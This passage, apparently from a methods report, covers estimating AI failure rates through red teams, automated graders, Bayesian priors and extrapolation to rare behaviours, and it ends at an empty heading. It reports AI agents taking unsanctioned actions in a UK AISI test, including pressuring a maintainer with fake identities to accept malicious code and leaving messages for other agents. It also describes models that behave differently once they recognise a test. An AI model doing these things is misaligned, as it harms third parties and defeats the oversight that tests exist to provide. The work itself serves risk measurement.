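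Forecasting skill may still matter for long-range questions. Scores on a few dozen questions contain a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation. If only 30% of the variance in the scores reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.3 × √0.3, or 0.16. The participants were also nearly all good forecasters, so their skill varied less, which weakens correlations further.

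A more basic difficulty is that the two kinds of question require different knowledge. Someone can predict benchmark scores very well and have no idea whether a highly capable AI system would escape human control, or whether people could stop it. In terms of the formula F × P × H, near-term questions about capabilities mostly test knowledge of F, the frequency of the triggering event. The tournament's experts and superforecasters could agree on F and still disagree about extinction because they disagree about P, the probability that the rest of the chain follows.

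If an expert is wildly overconfident about next year's incident counts, there is no reason to trust their estimate for a 1 in 100,000 catastrophe. A forecaster whose estimate of low risk relied on slow AI progress should raise it after the results on the four AI questions. But we can't use scores to choose directly between 3% and 0.38%. Nobody could calculate the scores after human extinction, and if humanity survives to 2100, the Brier scores of the two estimates will differ by less than 0.001.

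Organisers can learn more from events that lie between a benchmark score and a catastrophe, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server without permission, or a company failing to notice for a week that an agent has gone beyond its task. Before the year begins, the experts who expect disaster and those who don't could each state how likely they consider such events and how much each event would change their estimate of the larger risk. If the first group gives an event a 30% chance, the second gives it 3%, and it happens, the odds should shift tenfold towards the first group's view of that step. What happens at the later steps would still be uncertain.

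## How many failures a group of testers finds

A panel can only rate the failures on its list, so before it starts, the organiser should ask several people to look for failures separately and then merge their lists.

If each tester has a probability p of finding a certain failure, and the testers work independently, the chance that at least one of n testers finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that they all miss it.

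| Chance that one tester finds it | 5 testers | 20 testers | 100 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

For a 90% chance of finding the failure, the organiser needs seven testers if p is 30% and 114 if it is 2%.

Using an average p (the chance that one tester finds a given failure) for all failures overestimates how many a small group will find. Suppose a system has 20 failures with a p of 30% and 20 with a p of 2%. The average is 16%, which gives an estimate that five testers will find 58% of the failures. They will find about 46%, nearly all of them from the 20 with the higher p.

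A merged list should keep failures that only one tester reported. If each of five testers has a 2% chance of finding a particular failure, dropping single reports cuts the chance that it gets onto the list from 10% to 0.4%. The list will also contain every tester's false alarms, so someone has to check each entry, but checking a reported failure is much easier than finding it again.

### How far separate lists overlap

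Two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately carried out a failure mode and effects analysis of how staff use two antibiotics (summarised in Westgard, 2012, *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*). Each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also disagreed about which five failures were the most serious, and the second team's total risk score was nearly four times the first's.

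This is a poor result for reliability, but it makes merging the two lists worthwhile, because the combined list has about 83 failures, two-thirds more than either team found alone. Producing the second list takes a lot of staff time, though. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours of hospital staff time for a typical analysis of this kind.

Even the merged list left out the most commonly reported failure, omitted doses, which neither team had thought of. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the list with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Only 13 of the incidents (59%) were of a kind that the teams had listed. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 79%. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses. A hospital doctor who reviewed the analysis also noticed that it left out checking patients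 for allergies.

Usability researchers call such differences between lists the evaluator effect. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they found, 20% were on all four lists and 46% were on only one. The evaluators agreed more on severe problems, but 22% of those were still on only one list.

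*The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies by Hertzum and Jacobsen, found that evaluators find different problems from one another whether they are novices or experienced, and whether the system is simple or complex. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Agreement here is the number of problems both found as a percentage of all the problems either found. The two hospital teams shared 17 of their 83 failures, an agreement of 20%.

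These percentages depend on what counts as the same problem. One tester may write "deletes customer records" and another "runs clean-up commands without asking". MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* found only one study that defined when two descriptions match. An organiser should write such a rule before comparing the lists.

Merging lists can also make them more reliable. If all failures are equally easy to find and each group finds a share P of them, the expected agreement between two groups' lists is about P / (2 − P). The hospital teams' agreement of 20% corresponds to a P of 34%. If two such teams had merged their lists, P would have been 56%, and two of these merged lists would have had an agreement of 39%. With four teams per merged list, P would have been 81% and agreement 68%.

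### Estimating how many failures are missing

The overlap between two lists also gives an estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one team finds 30 failures, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures, there are 24 / 0.4 = 60 in total. The teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 of them, so 18 are still missing. In general,

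estimated total = (first list × second list) / shared failures.

The estimate is uncertain when the lists are short. In this example, the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 42 to 75 failures, so between 0 and 33 could be left to find. The estimate also depends on the matching rule. If a stricter judge accepted only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimated total would rise to 90.

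A more serious problem is that some failures are easy for everyone. Suppose a system has 100 failures: 20 easy ones that each team finds with a probability of 80%, and 80 hard ones that each team finds with a probability of 10%. On average, each team finds 16 easy failures and 8 hard ones, and they share 12.8 easy ones and 0.8 hard ones. The estimated total is

24 × 24 / 13.6 ≈ 42,

although the true total is 100. The teams have found about 34 failures, so the organiser would think that 8 were missing when 66 were.

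Easy failures make the estimate too low because they produce nearly all the overlap between the two teams' lists, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. If the two teams are equally likely to find any given failure, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 1 + V/m², where m is the average chance of finding a failure and V is the variance of that chance between failures. The factor is 1 only if all failures are equally easy to find. If the teams have different specialities, the estimate can be too high, because their lists overlap less than their thoroughness would suggest.

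For the hospital teams, the method gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures in total, 64 of which neither team found. The teams came from the same trust and probably had similar blind spots, so 147 is more plausible as a minimum than as a best guess.

### The chance that the next failure is new

A count of missing failures doesn't tell a company how often it will meet them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They instead estimate the chance that the next user meets a defect that testing has missed, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

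s / n,

where n is the number of observations and s is the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once.

Suppose a coding agent does 5,000 test tasks and fails 60 of them. The failures fall into 25 kinds, 15 of which appeared only once. The chance that the next task produces a new kind of failure is about 15/5,000, or 0.3%. Among the company's 20,000 tasks a year, the first new kind would appear after about 330 tasks on average.

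The estimate works because a failure that has appeared once is about as rare as one that hasn't appeared yet. A failure that occurs with probability p per task is still unseen after n tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the chance that the next task reveals a new failure. It adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the average value of s/n, which is slightly more. The argument holds even if some failures are more common than others.

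Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore call s/n a conservative upper bound, but it is too high only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of runs, so a company that tests once has almost an even chance of getting a figure that is too low.

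A safe upper limit needs a margin for error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives one guarantee that the estimate from 5,000 tasks has a 95% chance of being within about 7.2 percentage points of the truth. With an estimate of 0.3%, the true chance of a new failure could be as high as 7.5%. This worst-case guarantee is usually far too pessimistic.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a tighter limit that developers can also check after every test, stopping when it is low enough. With an ordinary 95% limit, repeated checking gives a developer many chances to stop at a misleadingly low value.

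One test of the method used about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, in which an AI judge had identified the failures and a program had grouped them into 538 kinds. At first, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95% confidence that this share was below 10%. A version that relied mostly on an AI judge's labels needed 896 verified labels instead of 3,045, but it required 8,943 sessions.

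Real testing could be slower still, because real users keep bringing new tasks. Li and colleagues drew sessions at random from a fixed set and could draw the same one again, so about a quarter of the first 3,000 draws would have been repeats.

Three conditions matter when an organiser uses these estimates:

- The test tasks have to resemble real use. Testers who deliberately look for failures meet them at different rates from ordinary users, so s/n from their reports gives the chance that the *next report* is new.
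- The organiser has to keep duplicate reports. On a tidy list with one entry per failure, every failure appears once and s/n is 100%.
- The system has to stay the same. If a crash used to stop 5% of tasks and the developer fixes it, those tasks will now run on into steps that no test has covered.

The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The organiser could enter 0.3% per task in the sum of F × P × H as the frequency of failures missing from the list, but would have no figure for their harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an extremely rare failure could do unlimited harm.

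### Larger, more varied and automated red teams

In a red-team exercise, skilled people, sometimes using tools, search for ways to make a system fail. The discovery formula suggests that varied backgrounds should help a great deal. Suppose a software engineer has a 1% chance of noticing a weakness in the backups and a database administrator has a 40% chance. A group of ten engineers has a 10% chance of finding it. Replacing two of them with administrators raises the chance to 67%.

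A large crowd can make up for a lack of specialists, but only if each member has some chance of success. If 457 people each have a 1% chance of finding the weakness, at least one of them will find it 99% of the time. If their chance is zero, because none of them can see the backups, a larger crowd won't help. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that repeating an exercise does not necessarily improve coverage if the organiser assembles the team in the same way.

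There is little direct evidence on whether a more varied group of testers finds more failures. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three public exercises, including one that enrolled 457 people in the United States and one that covered nine countries and languages. They argue that developers' own teams are often too similar to find the full range of harms. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly argues that members of the public reveal failures, such as cultural and linguistic ones, that experts may not anticipate. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source compares how many distinct failures mixed and uniform teams of the same size found.

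The number of participants can also overstate how many people contribute substantially to the testing. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to defeat language models in 30 set challenges. One person made nearly 18% of the attempts, and 41% of the participants never solved a challenge.

In the same data, people who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The researchers work for the company that runs the platform, and people who automate may simply be more skilled. More importantly for coverage, the challenges had fixed goals, so the result shows that automation helps people reach a known target, not that it finds failures nobody was looking for.

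Running the same tool more times, like adding testers with the same blind spots, can find more failures without finding new types. In an automated exercise in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), going from 20 to 100 runs raised the number of successful attacks from 10 to 54 but added no new types to the four already found. With a safeguard switched on, the search found only one type, however many runs it made.

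The curve may also be flat because the four types were so broad. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of kinds of failure grows logarithmically, so that each doubling of the observed failures adds about the same number of kinds, but says the decisive measurements are still missing. The coding-agent sessions don't fit that pattern, since at most 1,033 of them contained a failure and these produced 538 kinds, fewer than two sessions for each. Someone who sorted the same failures into four broad types would probably have stopped finding new types early. An organiser should therefore choose categories narrow enough that one fix would resolve every failure in a category.

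Automation finds more flaws in ordinary software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that firms given access to a frontier AI model through Project Glasswing found and disclosed many more vulnerabilities. But harmful behaviour by an AI agent is often harder to recognise than a software vulnerability, which is a familiar target.

A checklist can help testers look where they otherwise wouldn't. In the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Jackson and colleagues note that assessors also consider what could go wrong if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it. Asking "What if nobody does this step?" would probably have led the hospital teams to identify omitted doses. Testers should write their own lists before they see the checklist, though,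 because otherwise they will all share its gaps.

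## Combining red-team findings with automated test counts

A company with a merged list of failures knows what can go wrong with its coding agent but not how often. Suppose a red team needs 400 attempts to get the agent to delete a database together with its backups. This proves that the failure is possible, but not that it happens in 1 task out of 400, because the testers were trying to cause it and the company's engineers are not. A benchmark count, the number of failures in a fixed set of automatically scored tests, gives a rate, but only for inputs like those in the set.

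### Hard prompts and real use

The rate on difficult inputs can be a very poor guide to the rate in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the two for several of OpenAI's models. The difficult inputs were real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as scored by automated graders:

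| Disallowed content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real responses | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

No single conversion factor would work for every category. A company that divided every hard-prompt rate by 330, the ratio for harassment, would get a figure nearly four times too high for violence and more than five times too low for sexual content.

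Hard prompts also poorly predicted whether a new model would be better or worse than the last. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they gave the right direction in 7. Williams and colleagues got 12 of 13 right with a method they call deployment simulation. They took the beginnings of real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the failures. The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones, though the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

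Red-team findings are still necessary because nobody can count a failure they haven't thought of. A good finding also records the conditions that led to the failure, so the company can check its logs to see how often those conditions arise. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can find cases too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

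### The rule of three

Counts have their own difficulty with rare failures, because the count is usually zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the rule of three to a sample of 100,000 conversations. In a sample of that size, a failure with a true rate of about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

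For the coding agent, 3,000 clean tests leave an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, or 20 deletions a year. The company would need 300,000 clean tests to support a claim of 1 in 100,000. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that some industries require. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

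The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader notices every failure. If the 3,000 tests are 300 tasks run ten times each, and the agent behaves nearly the same way each time, the bound is closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 1,000. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

### Adding up the failure modes

An organiser can combine the sources by giving each one the part of the calculation it is suited to. The red team supplies the failure modes and the conditions that trigger them. Logs show what share of real tasks meet those conditions. Automated tests under the same conditions give a failure rate, and raters estimate the loss from each failure. For N tasks a year, the sum of F × P × H over all the failure modes, which is the expected annual loss, becomes

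N × Σ (share of tasks × failure rate × average loss).

Here is an invented example for the agent's 20,000 tasks:

| Failure mode | Share of tasks | Failures in tests | Estimated failures a year | Average loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a configuration file | 30% | 10 in 2,000 | 31.5 | $200 | $6,300 |
| Deletes live records while clearing test data | 2% | 4 in 1,000 | 1.8 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
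| Deletes records and backups during a migration | 0.1% | 0 in 500 | 0.02 | $2 million | $40,000 |

The total is about $55,000, and most of it comes from a failure that never occurred in the tests. With the raw counts, the last row would be zero and the total $14,000. But the red team has shown that the failure is possible, so its rate can't be zero. The table therefore estimates the rate as (k + ½)/(n + 1) for k failures in n tests, a common correction that Williams and colleagues also use. It comes from a *Jeffreys prior*, a standard starting point for someone who knows almost nothing about a rate.

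The total needs a range, which the organiser can get by Monte Carlo simulation, the method used in Murray and colleagues' risk models. A program draws a random value for each quantity from its probability distribution, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. If only the failure rates are uncertain, the 90% range in this example runs from about $12,000 to $170,000, and uncertainty about the shares and losses would widen it.

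More tests would help most in the last row, which accounts for nearly all of the range. Another 5,000 tests of migrations with no failures would cut that row from $40,000 to about $3,600. Since only 1 task in 1,000 is a migration, a tester who drew tasks at random would need 5 million to cover as many migrations. Stratified sampling avoids this by testing risky cases more heavily than they occur and then weighting the results by their real share, but it only works if the company knows which cases are risky.

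If the test database is simpler than the live one, all three failure rates may be too low for the same reason, so the simulation should draw one common correction for them rather than treat all the errors as independent. The total also needs a separate allowance for failures that nobody has found.

### Updating a panel's estimate

The Jeffreys prior includes nothing that specialists know about the agent. A panel's estimate can be used as the prior instead. According to Jackson and colleagues, one advantage of Bayesian methods is that analysts can refine estimates as results arrive from benchmarks, red-team exercises and incidents.

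For a failure rate, the usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). After k failures in n tests it becomes

Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with a mean of (a + k)/(a + b + n).

The panel's prior therefore counts like *a* + *b* earlier tests with *a* failures. Suppose the panel's answers fit Beta(0.5, 499.5). The prior then counts like 500 tests, and its mean is 0.5/500, or 1 in 1,000. Its 90% interval is wide, from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 260. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the mean falls to 0.5/3,500, or 1.4 in 10,000.

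The panel's confidence matters as much as its central estimate. Beta(5, 4,995) also has a mean of 1 in 1,000 but carries as much weight as 5,000 tests, with a 90% interval from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 550. The same 3,000 clean tests would lower its mean only to 6.3 in 10,000. If the experts were overconfident, the company would learn too little from its tests. The organiser should fit the distribution to the panel's whole range and collect the estimates before the experts see the test results, so that the results aren't counted twice.

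A prior can also come from the previous model's failure rates. The study by Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model. Deployment simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better, and it had the advantage mainly where rates had changed a lot. A company replacing one version of an agent with another could therefore show the panel the old version's record and ask how much the new version is likely to differ.

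### Discounting tests that differ from real use

The calculation above treats each test as if it were a real task. If the tests are short exercises on a clean database, the organiser may count each one as only a fraction w of a real task. With 3,000 clean tests and the prior worth 500, the mean becomes 0.5/(500 + 3,000w):

| Weight of each test | Equivalent real tasks | Estimated rate | Expected deletions in 20,000 tasks |
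|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 2.9 |
| 1/2 | 1,500 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 300 | 6.3 in 10,000 | 12.5 |
| 1/100 | 30 | 9.4 in 10,000 | 18.9 |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 makes the estimate more than four times as high for the same test results. An independent organiser or the panel should set the weight before anyone runs the tests, because a developer with clean results would favour a weight of 1.

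Calculating the weight at which the decision would change also helps. If the company will accept a rate of up to 5 in 10,000, it can release the agent only if each test is worth at least one sixth of a real task. Panel members may find it easier to say whether the weight is above or below one sixth than to agree on a number.

There is a little evidence on how well tests predict real failure rates when they differ from real use. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These old conversations worked surprisingly well for ordinary chat, and for the recent GPT-5 models the estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. For six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or about finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger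 than for the other categories. Chat-like exercises may therefore give poor estimates of how often a coding agent fails in these ways.

Discounting a test reduces its influence but doesn't correct its bias. Suppose a red team makes the agent fail in 30 of 200 attempts. At a weight of one tenth, this counts as 3 failures in 20 tasks and raises the panel's estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 150, even though the attempts may contain no information about ordinary tasks. Results from a deliberate search should therefore never enter the calculation as k and n. When the tests differ less from real use, the organiser can ask the panel how many times more often the agent would fail in real use than in the tests. If the answer could be as high as three, the upper bound from 3,000 tests without a failure rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000.

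### When the grader is wrong

Large test counts depend on automated graders, usually language models, and even a good grader can greatly overcount rare failures. Suppose an agent produces 100,000 outputs and the true failure rate is 0.1%. The grader flags 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs. This gives 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about nine flags in ten are false. The grader flags 1.09% of all outputs, about eleven times the true failure rate.

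The general formula for the flagged share, p, is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

where θ is the true failure rate, q₁ is the share of real failures the grader flags (its sensitivity), and q₀ is the share of harmless outputs it passes (its specificity). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ to get the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

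θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1)/0.89 = 0.001, the correct failure rate. But someone has to measure q₀ and q₁ by comparing the grader with human labels. If the organiser estimates the false-alarm rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.21%, and at 1.1% it becomes negative. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 labelled outputs, more than the whole test contains.

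The denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is Youden's J, a common measure of a grader's quality. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when J is low, and recommends reporting J. A high J is not enough when failures are rare, as in the example, where the grader has a J of 0.89.

Fiedler also warns against measuring a grader's errors on one model and applying the result to another. In a test with biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Using the same correction for both models can make the better one appear worse, with high apparent confidence. A company that measured its grader's errors on last year's agent should measure them again on the current one.

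### Reviewing a sample

*Prediction-powered inference* is a more direct way to combine a grader with human experts. The experts label a random sample of the outputs, and the estimate is

experts' failure rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate in the sample).

If the sample happens to contain fewer flags than usual, it probably contains fewer failures too, and the second term corrects for this. The experts' labels keep the estimate unbiased, so the grader is needed only to make it more precise. λ sets how much weight the grader gets. The original method set λ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, chooses the value that minimizes the variance.

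The choice of λ matters for rare failures. If experts label 5,000 of the 100,000 outputs and ignore the grader, the standard error is about 0.045 percentage points. With λ = 1, it is about three times as large, because the grader's false alarms far outnumber the real failures. The best λ is about 0.08, but it reduces the variance by only 7% compared with ignoring the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless outputs instead of 1%, the best λ would reduce the variance by about three quarters.

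Because the grader raises so many false alarms, it is better used to choose which outputs the experts read. They could review all 1,089 flagged outputs and a random 4,000 of the 98,911 others, which is about the same amount of work. They would find the 90 failures among the flagged outputs but probably none in the sample of 4,000, since only 10 failures are unflagged. If they found none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 74 unflagged failures, for a total of 90 to 164 in 100,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures the grader missed, so reviewing only the flagged outputs would hide it.

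*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the human-labelled sample, and a way to divide that sample to make the interval narrower. But all these corrections treat the experts' labels as correct. When experts disagree as much as the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses did, some of the remaining error comes from the labels.

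### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

In summer 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a count of serious failures that AISI had not been looking for. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, in which agents based on seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

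This is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. But the average hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% |

A different mix of models would have given a different overall rate, so the 8.2% says little about any one of them.

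Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 40 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

The count also comes from very unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. A company whose agent has filters, ordinary tasks and no open internet access can't use 8.2% as its own rate, and there is no good basis for deciding how much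 to lower it.

AISI counted 19 actions in the ten runs, which varied widely in seriousness. One agent left messages for other agents. Another tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities it had created to press the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions. A severity rating based only on the outcome would therefore be close to zero for all 19. AISI instead assessed each event for its potential to cause harm.

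Ratings of potential harm can change which rate matters most. Suppose raters put 12 of the actions at level 1, five at level 2, one at level 3 and the attack on the software project at level 4, with each level ten times worse than the last. The total is 12 + 50 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,162 units, and the attack accounts for 86% of it. The rate that matters most is then 1 in 122 rather than 10 in 122, with a 95% interval from about 0.14% to 4.5%. The upper end of that interval is more than 30 times the lower end, compared with about three times in the interval for all ten runs.

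AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. To rate potential harm, a panel needs specific questions, such as "If agents made 100 similar attempts on projects of this size, how many would the maintainers approve?" The organiser could multiply the resulting probability by the loss from a successful attack, and could use the answers to see whether the experts disagree about the agents or about the maintainers.

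### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

A zero count is more informative if the testers also measure how close each test came to failing. Jones and colleagues do this with the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that a model's response to it shows a certain behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Testers can calculate the chance of a specific harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

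Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities rise predictably with the number of queries. If 1 query in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), then −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by about the same fraction.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the most dangerous query among 100 succeeds once in 1 million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous among 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The most dangerous query among 100,000 would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, although none of the 1,000 tested queries came close to that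 rate. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold.

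Small chances of failure also add up over many queries. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure in use, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These forecasts are far better than treating a zero count as a zero rate, but they rest on strong assumptions. The researchers never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may answer billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods when an attack fails. Their experiments on power-seeking and self-preservation used multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what an agent does with real tools. To measure elicitation probabilities for a coding agent, testers would have to repeat whole tasks many times, which would cost much more.

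Deployment simulation reduces the difference between tests and real use, but it can still miss rare failures because it covers far fewer conversations. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest stratified sampling for such cases, but caution that even this would fail if a new model ability created a risk that old conversations don't bring out.

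### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it identified 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases when tested for misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.12% in real use.

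A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, but it may also behave worse if it thinks that nothing is real. AISI can't yet say how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and its findings so far are mixed. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, so an organiser can't correct for it by always raising the estimate.

The possibility does limit what clean tests can show. Suppose the panel with the Beta(0.5, 499.5) prior also gives a 5% chance that the agent recognises every test and never fails one, whatever it does in real use. If the tests work, the chance of 3,000 clean results is about 38%. If the agent recognises them, it is 100%. By Bayes' rule, the clean results raise the chance of recognition from 5% to 12%, and the estimated failure rate is

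0.12 × 10 + 0.88 × 1.4 ≈ 2.5 in 10,000,

instead of 1.4. After 100,000 clean tests, the chance of recognition is 43% and the estimate has risen to 4.3 in 10,000. Beyond a certain point, another clean result mainly suggests that something is wrong with the tests.

More realistic tests address the cause. In deployment simulation, the model's rates of recognising a test and of reasoning about oversight were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Agents are harder to simulate because their tasks depend on files, networks and other tools, and testers can't run an unreleased agent on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a GPT-5.4-based checker mistook its records for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.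 Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%. A more capable agent may notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed, so testers should repeat the check with the model they are about to release.

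## Turning benchmark scores into probabilities of harm

The tests described so far count an agent's own failures. Developers also test how much a model could help an attacker by counting its successes, such as the hacking exercises it solves. A model that solves 30 of 40 exercises may or may not help criminals break into a company, so someone has to judge from the score how much it would help them.

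Murray and colleagues asked their workshop panel about one benchmark task at a time: if this is the hardest task that a model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with access to the model to create working malware? Repeating the question for harder tasks gives a curve that maps benchmark results to probabilities. Anyone who later runs the benchmark on a new model can read a probability off the curve without reconvening the panel. The difference between that probability and the chance of success without AI is the model's *uplift*.

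The question covers one step of a longer attack, in which the group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, moves through the network, and steals data or demands a ransom. The experts had to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group could use the model's full abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by having a copy of the model. If only half of all groups had that access, and the chance of success were 60% with the model and 25% without it, the overall chance would be 42.5%.

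### The malware workshop

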